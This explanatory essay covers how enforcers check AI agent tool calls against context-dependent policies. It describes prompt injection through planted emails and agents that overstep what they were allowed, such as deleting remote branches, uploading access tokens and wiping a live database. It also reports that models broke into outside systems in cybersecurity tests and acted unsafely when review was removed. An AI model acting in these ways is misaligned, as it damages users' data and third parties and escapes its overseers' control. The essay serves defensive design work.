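# Why the same AI agent action can be harmless or destructive, and how policy can tell the difference

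## What does an AI agent do, and what decides whether an action runs?

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that let it read a file, run a command, send an email or make a payment. Some agents write and repair software, and others work as personal assistants that sort mail, keep notes or arrange travel. Because their tools change things outside the conversation, their errors can do lasting damage. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents emptied users' inboxes, deleted production databases (the live databases a business runs on) and attacked outside infrastructure.

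Agents also delete things as an ordinary part of their work. Exactly the same command can be routine on one occasion and disastrous on another, so anyone who wants to block only the disastrous uses has to identify them before the command runs.

### The agent loop

AI agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The harness runs any call the model requests, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. By then, Bolin notes, the agent may have made hundreds of calls.

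Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for a kit developers use to build agents, describes a short job. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model's first call runs the tests, and three fail. Its next calls read the file and the tests. It then requests an edit and a second test run, and when everything passes, it tells the user. The user made one request, and the model chose every step after that based on the results so far.

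Each of these calls, together with its arguments (which file, which recipient, what text), is an action. The model only produces text that describes a call, and the harness carries the call out. Before the harness does so, other software can inspect the proposed action and stop it.

### The enforcer and the policy

A component called the enforcer makes this check. It compares every proposed action with a policy, a rule or set of rules that fixes which actions may run and under what conditions, and releases or blocks the action. In Anthropic's kit, the model chooses which tools to call, and the developer controls whether those calls run. The developer can approve some tools in advance, forbid others, require a person's consent, or attach code that examines each call before it runs. When the enforcer blocks a call, the model receives the refusal instead of the tool's result. The model then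 usually tries another approach or reports that it could not continue, so a blocked action need not end the task.

Enforcers differ in how much they examine, and some check more than the text of the command. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) suspends the call, predicts the state the system would be in if the call ran, and checks that state against the policy. If the state passes, the tool runs. Otherwise, the monitor discards the prediction and sends the agent feedback. The enforcer in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) builds a description of the action, including its type, arguments and surrounding messages, and consults a record of who is behind the request.

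In computer security, an enforcer is called a reference monitor. The classic description is in Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough for analysts to test completely. Commercial systems of the day did not meet these conditions. One Honeywell operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check, and most of it ran in a mode that turned off the memory checks. Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* restated the second condition as the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system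 to check every access to every object for authority.

An enforcer that consults a language model about each action cannot meet the third condition, since nobody can test such a model exhaustively. Even an enforcer that meets all three conditions guarantees only that the system applies its policy, which may be a bad one.

The simplest kind of policy is a static one, which someone writes before the task is known and which applies to every task. For example, it might let the agent read any file but never delete one. Whether such a rule gives the right answer depends on the context, which is everything outside the text of the call that affects whether the call is appropriate. This includes the request, the session history, the system's state and the people involved. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to back up important files. The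 context includes the names and contents of the files, the user's job, whether the material belongs to the user or to an employer, and where the user keeps backups, little of which appears in a copy command.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature of the company's coding agent in which a model, rather than the user, approves or blocks actions. The engineers who built it list four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

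An overeager agent understands the goal and works towards it, but goes further than the user would approve, perhaps by using a password it happened to find or by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are lines of work that a software team keeps on a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a production database. This behaviour is hard to catch because each step resembles sensible problem-solving.

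In an honest mistake, the agent has wrong information and misjudges how far an action's effects will reach. For example, it treats a shared resource as a test resource, or assumes somebody else's branch is its own.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe a phishing email that contains a script. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but the agent runs the script when it reads the email. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the results of tool calls as text in the same prompt, and it may follow instructions in either.

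The last reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. The engineers wrote that they did not currently see this in practice, though they evaluate every model for it before release. Tiffany and colleagues use the word more loosely, applying "misaligned", in quotation marks, to an agent that took inappropriate actions for a benign goal. That is closer to what the engineers call overeagerness, so the boundary between the first category and the last is not firm.

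The boundary matters less for the enforcer, because blocking the action is the defence in all four cases. Prompt injection complicates the enforcer's design because the attacker writes part of the context. An enforcer that reads more of the context has more information but is also easier to deceive.

An enforcer's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. An enforcer could bring either rate to zero by blocking everything or allowing everything, so both are needed to judge it. Even a low false positive rate is noticeable, because an agent makes many calls in one job. At a rate of 1 per cent, an agent that makes 300 harmless calls will be wrongly blocked about three times. Most of these blocks only require a retry, but a false negative may do far more harm, because a single deletion can be irreversible.

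### Six situations at a clinic

Suppose a medical clinic uses an agent as an office assistant. The agent can send email, look people up in the address book and manage the folders that hold patient records. Staff instruct it in ordinary language. The table shows three invented pairs of situations. The text of the call is identical within each pair.

| Pair | The call | Harmless case | Destructive case |
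|---|---|---|---|
| A. Recipient | Email the test result to K. Lee | K. Lee is the patient's physician | K. Lee is the patient's employer |
| B. Environment | Delete the records folder | The folder is on a test copy of the system | The folder is on the live system and has no backup |
| C. Request | Delete the 2019 folder on the live system | The user wrote "delete the 2019 folder, it has been archived" | The user wrote "which folders could we delete?" |

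Pair A follows an example from a conference talk by Tsai and Bagdasarian, in which the same medical result is emailed either to a doctor or to the patient's manager. The address line shows the recipient's name but not their relation to the patient. Once the manager has read the result, no command can undo the disclosure.

In Pair B, the staff member makes the same request in the same words both times, but the agent is working on a different machine. The path in the call doesn't show which one, because a useful test copy mirrors the live system, including its folder names. Someone may have chosen the machine before the session began. An honest mistake is most likely in this case.

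The two cases in Pair C differ in what the user has permitted. Anthropic's engineers instruct the model that approves actions to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not a directive. By the same reading, a user who asks which folders could go wants a list, and an agent that deletes one has been overeager. This pair is less clean than the other two because in the first request the user also says that an archive exists. A policy has to deal with both permission and damage, which are separate matters. If the user is wrong about the archive, the deletion is authorized but still destroys the records. If there is an archive in the second case too, the clinic can recover from the deletion even though it was unauthorized.

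Different causes among the four can lead to the same action in a pair. The agent might make the same call, sending the test result to the employer, because it confused two people called Lee or because an email in the clinic's inbox contained planted instructions to send it there.

### Why older software could manage with fixed permissions

Commands that depend on context are much older than AI agents, but for most software somebody knew in advance what the program or its user was there to do. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example of an airline booking system, a human reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply, and a boarding agent may also print a flight's passenger list. The airline can write these permissions down once because neither job changes from one customer to the next. Their principle of least privilege, which gives every program and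 user only the privileges "necessary to complete the job", requires that somebody can say what the job is. Anderson likewise had the monitor check each access against a list based on the user, the function of the program, or both.

A general-purpose agent has a different job with every request. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that sends money. Calling it is right when the user has asked the agent to refund the person who sent a payment last week, but it is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. The only purpose anyone can set in advance is to do what the user asks, which is too broad to yield a meaningful rule. A static policy must either permit payments, which allows the theft, or forbid them, which prevents the refund.

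The route to the goal is also unknown in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that code fixes which component calls which in conventional distributed systems, whereas an agent composes its steps while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has read. In the paper's example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or pass them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party, and permission for one route need not cover the other. For the same reason, the paper distinguishes between having a tool available and being authorized to use it. The clinic's assistant can email anyone in the address book, but that does not authorize it to send a test result to all of them.

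Some researchers have concluded that a policy should be written for each task, and in both Tsai and Bagdasarian's system Conseca and the later Sapien, a model writes it. However, agents differ from older software in this respect only by degree. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that rules fixed in advance already worked poorly for file systems and operating systems, which serve many purposes, and that some agents will have work narrow enough for existing methods of access control. If the clinic's assistant only confirmed appointments, its developer could leave out the tool that deletes folders and withhold the test results, and none of the six situations would arise. The assistant has the tool and access to the results because the staff sometimes need a folder deleted or a result sent.

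## Can the danger of an action be judged from the action alone?

An enforcer that reads only the text of a call must give the same answer whenever the text is the same. It will therefore get one case wrong in each of the clinic's three pairs, and its designer can only choose which one. Deciding at random does not help, because an enforcer that blocks 30 per cent of these calls at random stops 30 per cent of the harmless ones and lets through 70 per cent of the harmful ones. Its false positive and false negative rates add up to 100 per cent whatever share it blocks.

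For pairs like these, then, the danger of an action cannot be judged from the action alone. It is less clear how much context an enforcer needs, and how much worse it performs without that context.

### A formal definition of context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, treat security as a relation between an action and its context, not as a property of the action alone. In their example, an instruction to delete file 13 can be a legitimate clean-up or an attack, depending on who gave it and what the user wanted. Tsai and Bagdasarian make a similar point about deleting an email, which may be right or wrong depending on its contents, whether the aim is to erase sensitive mail or clear out junk, and whether the account is for work or personal use.

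Siu and colleagues define the context at each step as a tuple, an ordered list of six components:

C = (request, history, memory, environment state, authenticated sources, permission graph)

The history holds every earlier action in the task and its result. Memory is what the agent keeps from one session to the next, and the environment state describes outside systems such as the file store. Authenticated sources are the users and system processes whose identity the system has confirmed. The permission graph records which sources may access or pass information to which others. An action is secure only if the following four properties hold.

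| Property | Condition | A violation at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The request is one the agent may pursue, and the history so far serves it | Asked to tidy one folder, the agent starts reorganizing the billing system |
| Action alignment | This particular call serves the request | While looking up an address, the agent opens an unrelated patient's record |
| Source authorization | The instructions behind the call came from authenticated sources | The agent deletes a folder because an incoming email told it to |
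| Data isolation | The permission graph allows each piece of information to go where the call sends it | The agent emails a test result to the patient's employer |

Nobody can read these facts directly off a running language model. Siu and colleagues therefore assume five oracle functions, idealized components that always return the right answer. One identifies which inputs acted as instructions for a call, and another traces each input to its source. A third extracts the objective from the request, and the last two judge whether the history and the next call serve that objective. The oracles resemble ideal functions in cryptography, which specify what a protocol must achieve whether or not anyone can build a perfect version. Real defences approximate them, for instance by asking a language model whether a call fits the task. Siu and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to determine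 which input caused an action.

A filter for suspicious text is not enough. A cooking assistant may read an online recipe with an instruction to bake at 350°F, and an office assistant may read a malicious email with an instruction to send out all the customer data. Both instructions come from unauthenticated outsiders, but only the recipe's serves the user's request.

### Does an enforcer need all of it?

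Siu and colleagues go too far when they claim that any defence that does not verify all four properties against the full context is "structurally incapable" of separating the attacks in their examples from the legitimate cases. Their two file-deletion cases differ both in who is authenticated and in what the user wanted, so checking either fact would separate them. At the clinic, a defence needs to check only K. Lee's relation to the patient to separate the cases in Pair A, and only the machine's identity to separate those in Pair B.

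The paper also makes a narrower claim, correctly, that an enforcer that ignores one component of the context cannot distinguish cases that differ only in that component. For any component an enforcer ignores, someone can construct a pair of cases that defeats it. Whether such pairs occur often enough to matter is an empirical question.

The paper's empirical evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents read. A filter that limited the agent to the tools its task needed cut successful attacks by 88 per cent, and a detector of planted instructions cut them by 86 per cent. Marking off untrusted text or repeating the user's request cut them by at most 28 per cent. Siu and colleagues infer that checks of purpose work best. The tool filter's result fits that reading, but the detector's fits it poorly because the detector scans incoming text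 and does not examine the agent's call. When there was no attack, the detector also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent.

The formal definition also includes a redundant condition on the sources of instructions. To let agents follow recipes, it accepts instructions from an unauthenticated source as long as the resulting call serves the user's request. But action alignment already requires every call to serve the request, so the source condition blocks nothing that action alignment would allow. This contradicts one of the paper's own examples, in which a user asks the cooking assistant to order ingredients and the recipe page includes an instruction to use a particular payment card. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation even though the purchase serves the request, but their formula would allow it unless the permission graph happened to forbid it.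 One repair would be to check whether the source is allowed to set that particular detail, since a recipe may set the oven temperature but not choose the card.

The tuple includes the environment state, but none of the five oracles takes it as an input. In Pair B, the staff member makes the same request on the test copy and on the live system. If nothing in the history identifies the machine, and staff have permission to manage both copies, the harmless deletion and the destructive one get the same result on all four properties. The framework mainly defines authorization rather than damage. Siu and colleagues drew up their list from attacks described in 87 papers. They do not claim that it is complete, and they acknowledge that it does not capture how changes to the environment accumulate.

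### What ignoring the context costs

Suppose an enforcer receives 1,000 identical delete calls, of which 20 are harmful. A wrong block costs 1 unit, for the delay and the retry, and a harmful deletion costs 100. Let p be the share of harmful calls among those the enforcer cannot tell apart. Blocking one of them has an expected loss of 1 − p, because the block is a mistake whenever the call is harmless. Allowing it has an expected loss of 100p. Blocking is cheaper when

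1 − p < 100p, which means p > 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

Here p is 2 per cent, so the best rule available to this enforcer is to block every deletion. That stops 980 harmless deletions, for a loss of 980. Allowing every deletion would give a loss of 2,000, and blocking a random portion would give a loss somewhere in between.

Suppose the enforcer also receives a flag that shows whether each call will run on a live system, and that 100 of the calls will, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones.

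| Where the call runs | Calls | Harmful | p | Cheaper decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | 100 | 18 | 18% | Block | 82 |
| Elsewhere | 900 | 2 | 0.22% | Allow | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | | | 282 |

The loss falls from 980 to 282. The reduction comes entirely from the 898 harmless deletions that the enforcer no longer blocks, but two harmful deletions now run, and none did without the flag. Whether that is a good trade depends on the loss of 100 assigned to each harmful deletion that runs. If that loss were more than 449, the enforcer should block both groups, and if it were less than about 4.6, it should allow both. The flag would make no difference in either case. When a harmful run adds c times as much loss as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/(1 + c).

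An ideal judge knows the true probabilities and always makes the decision with the lower expected loss. More information may not help such a judge, but it never raises the lowest loss the judge can achieve, because the judge can ignore it. After learning the flag, the judge could still block all 1,000 calls and lose 980, so its best result cannot be worse than that. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, states the result in terms of error rates. For any false negative rate the designer will tolerate, finer information never increases the lowest possible false positive rate. The underlying comparison goes back to Blackwell (1953).

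Blocking an agent's call often changes what the enforcer receives next, because the agent tries something else. Ray's theorem assumes no such change. Ray ran 389 tasks containing planted instructions with and without an enforcer built on a small language model. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the enforcer, and in five it succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those five to the agent taking a different path after a block. A designer therefore cannot measure an enforcer's real loss just by running it on old logs.

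Real judges also fall short of the ideal one because they may not use the information they are given. In another experiment, Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical calls and identical instructions. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other, unauthorized case it came from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the call would rank the unauthorized case as riskier half the time, because the calls are the same. When models were also given the source, one with 0.5 billion parameters still scored 50 per cent, one with 3 billion scored 56.1 per cent, and one with 7 billion scored 96.7 per cent.

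### Harm that builds up over several steps

Sometimes the missing context is the agent's own earlier behaviour. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe an agent that has to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. It searches a database, reads customers' emails, saves what it finds in a working file and sends a message containing the raw customer data through an external email service. An enforcer that judged each call separately would probably approve all of them.

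Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a repository and later runs a command that opens the repository to every user of the system. The two steps may be far apart, and each serves the task, but together they expose the file. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,653 test cases in which steps that look legitimate add up to something harmful.

The steps look harmless only without their history. If the enforcer has a record that the agent read customer data and put it in the message, it can identify the email as the harmful step and block it. The same email call would be fine after a different history, so this is another case in which context determines whether a call is harmful.

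Dhodapkar and Pishori tested how much a short summary of an agent's history helps a monitor catch violations. They ran Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 40 simulated tasks and recorded 357 runs. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It then looks up how often earlier runs of the same type went from that state to a violation within a few steps. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7 per cent of the runs with violations and raised a false alarm on 11.8 per cent of the safe ones. A language model that judged each step on its own caught 52.6 per cent, with false alarms on 38.2 per cent. Showing that model the last three actions raised its false alarm rate to 47.1 per cent, which suggests that extra context can mislead a language model acting as a judge.

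The comparison favours the monitor, because Dhodapkar and Pishori used largely the same rules to label the violations as to update the monitor's state. Those rules depend on which tool ran and how sensitive the files were, but not on what the email said, so a run could count as a leak even if the agent removed the customer data before sending its summary. The experiment is good evidence that three stored facts can predict a label that depends on history, but much weaker evidence about how many real leaks the monitor would catch.

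### What an enforcer can enforce in principle

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that only safety properties can be enforced by watching a program's steps and halting it before a forbidden one. These are policies under which some identifiable bad thing must never happen. A violation must be visible in the run itself, without comparison to other possible runs. It must also show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

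One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The enforcer needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, where it permits both reading and sending. A read moves it to the second, where it permits everything except sending. An enforcer that examined each call in isolation could not apply this policy and would have to forbid all reading or all sending.

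Even the full history is not enough for some policies. Whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on whether the message would have been different if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show that. An enforcer also cannot guarantee that every paying customer will eventually receive a service, because at any moment the service might still arrive. Ray applies this to agents with a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The enforcer cannot reverse a payment after it goes through, and blocking the payment also stops the runs in which the confirmation would have come.

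A designer can replace an unenforceable policy with a stricter, enforceable one. The ban on sending after reading prevents an agent from emailing the contents of a file, but it also prevents the clinic's assistant from reading a test result and sending it to the patient's physician, which is part of its job.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) examines what an enforcer loses when it stores less of a program's execution history. An enforcer with no memory can only apply a fixed list of permitted and forbidden calls. One with a "shallow" history stores which events have occurred but not their order. This is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's.

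Fong proved that enforcing some policies requires knowing the order of past events. Suppose a policy permits only the sequences abcd and badc, and their beginnings. After a and then b, the next event must be c, but after b and then a, it must be d. A shallow history contains the same set, {a, b}, in both cases. To permit both sequences, the enforcer must allow either c or d next, so it also allows abdc, which the policy forbids. The clinic would have this problem with a rule that the agent may delete a folder only if someone has backed it up since its last edit. "Edit, back up" and "back up, edit" leave the same set of events, but in the second case the deletion would destroy the latest changes.

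An agent's enforcer can store the order of calls without difficulty, since the harness already records every call. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks rules against the whole recorded run, and some of the rules Sapien writes for a task also depend on earlier calls. Recognizing the relevant events is harder. Schneider warned that a ban on sending messages works only if the enforcer identifies every way of sending one, including those deep in the system. An agent with a command line has many ways to send a message.

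Ray separates the facts an enforcer can establish exactly from those it can only estimate. A running total is enough to cap payments to one recipient, and a stored flag is enough to stop all sending after the user revokes access. But a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires someone or something to decide whether a text contains personal data. In practice that is often a language model, and if its answer is wrong, the enforcer can make the wrong decision even though it applies the rule perfectly.

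### When a rule without context does well

The loss formula also shows which actions can be judged with little context. For 1,000 identical calls, the best fixed rule loses 1,000 times the smaller of 1 − p and 100p. Perfect knowledge would reduce that loss to zero, so context can't save more than this amount. The shares in the table are invented.

| Call | p | Best fixed rule | Loss per 1,000 calls |
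|---|---|---|---|
| List the files in a folder | 0.001% | Allow | 1 |
| Delete a folder | 2% | Block | 980 |
| Publish the clinic's password file | 99% | Block | 10 |

The loss is greatest, at about 990, when the share of calls that are harmful equals the threshold of 1/101, so the deletion example is close to the worst case. A fixed rule keeps the loss to 10 or less only if at most 1 call in 10,000 is harmful or at least 99 in 100 are.

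Many of the tool calls agents make may well be low-risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface. Most were low-risk, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that only a small share of the agent's actions need review by its action classifier. Sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a command can affect, and lists of approved commands already cover many of the others.

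These figures do not give p directly, because an irreversible action such as emailing a customer is usually harmless, and a reversible one may be a step towards a leak. Anthropic also had to classify each call in isolation, so its figures cannot measure harm spread over a sequence of calls.

The value of p is not fixed for a given command either. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment, 3 per cent of the code-debugging runs ended in a violation by their labels, compared with 100 per cent of the runs that involved research and communication. If the enforcer always allows searches and file reads, an attacker can also write a prompt injection that uses those calls as much as possible, which makes their p higher than in ordinary use.

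A designer can also limit the damage from harmful calls instead of trying to recognize them. Suppose the clinic keeps good backups, so that a harmful deletion causes a loss of 10 instead of 100. The threshold rises from 1/101 to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With p still at 2 per cent, the best fixed rule is now to allow all 1,000 deletions, for a total loss of 200. This rule needs no context, and its loss is lower than the enforcer's 282 with the flag and no backups. Backups don't help with Pair A, because the harm there is a disclosure.

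## Which facts about the surroundings change the danger, and do agents notice them?

In the deletion example, knowing one fact about the surroundings, whether a call would run on a live system, cut the enforcer's loss by more than two thirds. Other facts can matter as much. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into six "risk mechanisms" and tests whether 20 language models act differently when one of these facts changes.

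### Six risk mechanisms

| Mechanism | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity: what the action itself delivers, moves or exposes | An email with a scheduling error | An email with leaked credentials |
| Scale: how many people, files or systems it touches directly | A message to one person | The same message to all employees |
| Target susceptibility: how sensitive or defenceless the affected party is | Operational logs | Health records |
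| System dependency: how much else relies on the thing affected | A personal draft | A company-wide email template |
| Oversight: whether anything can stop the action before it takes effect | The tool demands confirmation | The tool acts at once |
| Reversibility: whether anyone can restore the earlier state | A deleted file that is still in the bin | Confidential information posted in public |

Harm intensity describes the action's direct result, and the other five describe the conditions around it. Shang and colleagues took this division from disaster research, which separates a hazard's strength from how many people it reaches and how vulnerable they are. The mechanisms can vary independently. For example, an email template is a single file, so an edit to it is small in scale even if every team depends on it. Permanently deleting temporary files is usually harmless, even though it can't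 be undone.

In the loss formula, five of the mechanisms change how much damage a harmful call does, while oversight changes the chance that the call takes effect. Suppose a reviewer at the clinic catches nine out of ten harmful deletions. The threshold for blocking then rises to 1/11, as it did with good backups. If the reviewer goes on holiday, the threshold drops back to 1/101. An agent should therefore be more careful when nobody will check its work.

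The list is about damage. Of the clinic's three pairs, only Pair B has cases that differ on the listed facts, because the live folder has no backup and the clinic depends on it. Pairs A and C depend on who ought to have the test result and what the user permitted, which the list doesn't cover.

### Changing one fact at a time

Shang and colleagues started from R-Judge, an existing collection of recorded agent runs, and took the 157 in which the risk arose from ordinary use without an attacker. They cut each recording where the information that made the situation risky first appeared. In 54 cases, they made a second cut just before the agent acted on that information. The model under test receives everything before the cut and writes one thought and one action.

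Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote these 211 openings, changing one property at a time. It could change what the user wrote and what the environment returned, but not the recorded agent's earlier steps. Most of the edits raised one of the six risks, and the others made the risk harder to notice, for instance by disguising it. Three models reviewed the 916 results and kept 650.

In one recording, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and a warning appears that a video editor is still running and data may be lost. The example agent clicked "shutdown anyway". When an edit replaced the video editor with a half-finished database migration, or with one that involved patient records, the agent waited. When an edit removed the warning, so that the shutdown would run silently, the agent advised the user to save the work but let the shutdown go ahead.

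An agent that refused every request would never do anything unsafe on such items. To detect such an agent, Shang and colleagues wrote many of the items in two versions. An item has a safe path if at least one action carries out the request and avoids the risk. In the safe version of the shutdown, for example, the user has saved everything, so the agent can proceed. If no action does both, the item has no safe path, and the agent has to warn, ask, refuse or propose something else. The test has 1,249 items, 625 with a safe path and 624 without one.

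A panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, decides by majority whether each action was safe. Shang and colleagues checked this method by comparing the votes of a larger panel of five models with labels from three people on each of 84 actions. The panel and the people agreed on 66 actions (78.6 per cent). They agreed on 37 of the 38 actions where the five models were unanimous, but on only 29 of the 46 where the models were split. The three-model panel was about as accurate on the full set of labels and cost less to run.

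### What the models noticed

The five frontier models acted unsafely on 26.8 to 40.0 per cent of items when no safe path existed, and on 5.4 to 7.4 per cent when one did. The ordinary open-weight models, which anyone can download, acted unsafely on 57.9 to 82.6 per cent of items without a safe path and on 12.0 to 21.5 per cent of items with one.

The low rates on the safe-path items are weak evidence that a model notices context. Carrying out the request is usually safe there, so a model that ignored the context and carried out every request would also do well. The items without a safe path are a better test, and on them the frontier models held back or changed course in 60 to 73 per cent of cases. They rarely refused on the safe-path items, where outright refusals made up at most 2.9 per cent of their safe responses. So the frontier models do respond to context, but they miss it often enough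 to matter for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

The models that Shang and colleagues compared on this point responded more to harm intensity and the target's sensitivity than to scale and oversight. Without a safe path, their average unsafe rate was 38 per cent when the edit raised harm intensity and 41 per cent when it made the target more sensitive. The rate was 57 per cent for edits to scale and 60 per cent for edits to oversight. The shutdown example fits this pattern, since the agent stopped for patient records but not for a missing prompt.

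To isolate the effect of an edit, Shang and colleagues looked at cases in which a model had acted safely on the original item. When an edit removed the review before execution, 45 of 86 such cases (52.3 per cent) became unsafe. When an edit increased the scale, 14 of 78 (17.9 per cent) did. Because a model's output varies, a few of these cases would probably have changed on a second try without any edit, but the lower figure for scale suggests that this variation explains only part of the effect of removing review. That effect also differed widely between models, with 16 of 44 cases becoming unsafe for the four frontier models in this comparison and 18 of 22 for the three ordinary open-weight models.

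This effect is backwards, since the loss formula implies that agents should be more cautious when nobody is checking. One published case suggests a reason. A user asks an agent to check a customer list for sensitive data and then share it with an outside marketing agency. The list contains names, personal emails and phone numbers, and most of the models stopped to ask, removed data or refused. In the edited version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and will be unavailable. All nine models in the comparison then sent the file, and most described it using the user's phrase.

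In this case, the edit changed the oversight, but it also had the user give permission and supply a harmless description of the file. A human assistant might well have sent it too. People often remove a check by telling the agent to go ahead without asking, so permission and the loss of a check tend to occur together in practice. But the 52.3 per cent may partly measure how far models defer to a user's approval, as well as whether they notice that a safeguard has gone.

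Recognizing a risk helped but did not guarantee a safe action. The judges graded whether each model's written thought ignored the risk, mentioned it as a plain fact, treated it as a reason for concern, or predicted a specific consequence. When the thought only mentioned the risk, unsafe rates were still 75 to 95 per cent. Among frontier models, the rate fell by 33 to 67 percentage points when the thought expressed concern. Even so, these models acted unsafely in roughly 13 to 22 per cent of cases where their thoughts expressed concern or predicted a consequence. In the edited version of the customer list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited privacy law and then shared the file.

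These rates do not show how often agents cause harm in use. Each item tests only the next step after a history produced by another agent, so a model cannot later correct a mistake or make it worse. Models also wrote the edits, reviewed them and judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did all three and was one of the models tested. Replacing the judge that came from the same company as the tested model changed the share of safe actions by at most 2 points, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results. The possibility that some edits changed several things at once is harder to rule out. People who audited early versions found that the mechanisms sometimes changed together, and the customer list example suggests that later reviews did not remove every such case.

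### Agents that are wrong about where they are

Several of the six mechanisms can depend on which machine an agent is working on. On a test copy, a deletion affects no patients, no other system depends on the folder, and the clinic can make a new copy. An agent that mistakes a live system for a test copy will therefore misjudge all three.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organizations during tests. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and revised Anthropic's explanation. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to find a secret hidden on a target machine. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. No prompt listed the systems the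 model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What its reasoning stated | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It was inside a sealed replica of the internet | Broke into an outside company's system, then stopped when it recognized the company as real |
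| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but belonged to the exercise | Attacked the company in four runs, downloading user data and deleting records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | Took control of an outsider's system and read one person's personal information |

In July, Anthropic argued that whether an action counts as aligned or harmful depends on what the model believes about its situation. That may be a fair way to judge the model, but the security company's database was open to an intruder regardless of what the model believed. An enforcer has to prevent the damage, so it has to determine what the target actually is.

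The September assessment also gives reasons to doubt that the models' statements were honest readings of the evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own, and they classed 79 per cent as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as real for about 1 per cent of its actions and described it as part of the simulation for 72 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the fresh copies were asked the question directly, while the model in the incident often did not address it. But the gap is very large, and it means that the model judged worse with the whole history than with a single output, which an ideal judge would never do.

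The researchers then replayed the incident, adding signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The model acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. As in AURA-Eval, the model could recognize a risk and act anyway. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

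Anthropic suggests that training may contribute. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may lean towards concluding that it is in one whenever it is unsure. In a simulated replication of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The newer models did this only after stating that the environment was fake. Because they were right, it is hard to know how they would act on a real system.

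### A live database in place of a disposable one

The same kind of error can happen in routine work. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes a July 2026 Reddit post in which a developer said Claude's coding agent wiped their entire database within ten minutes. According to a more detailed retelling of the post in Antipov's Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

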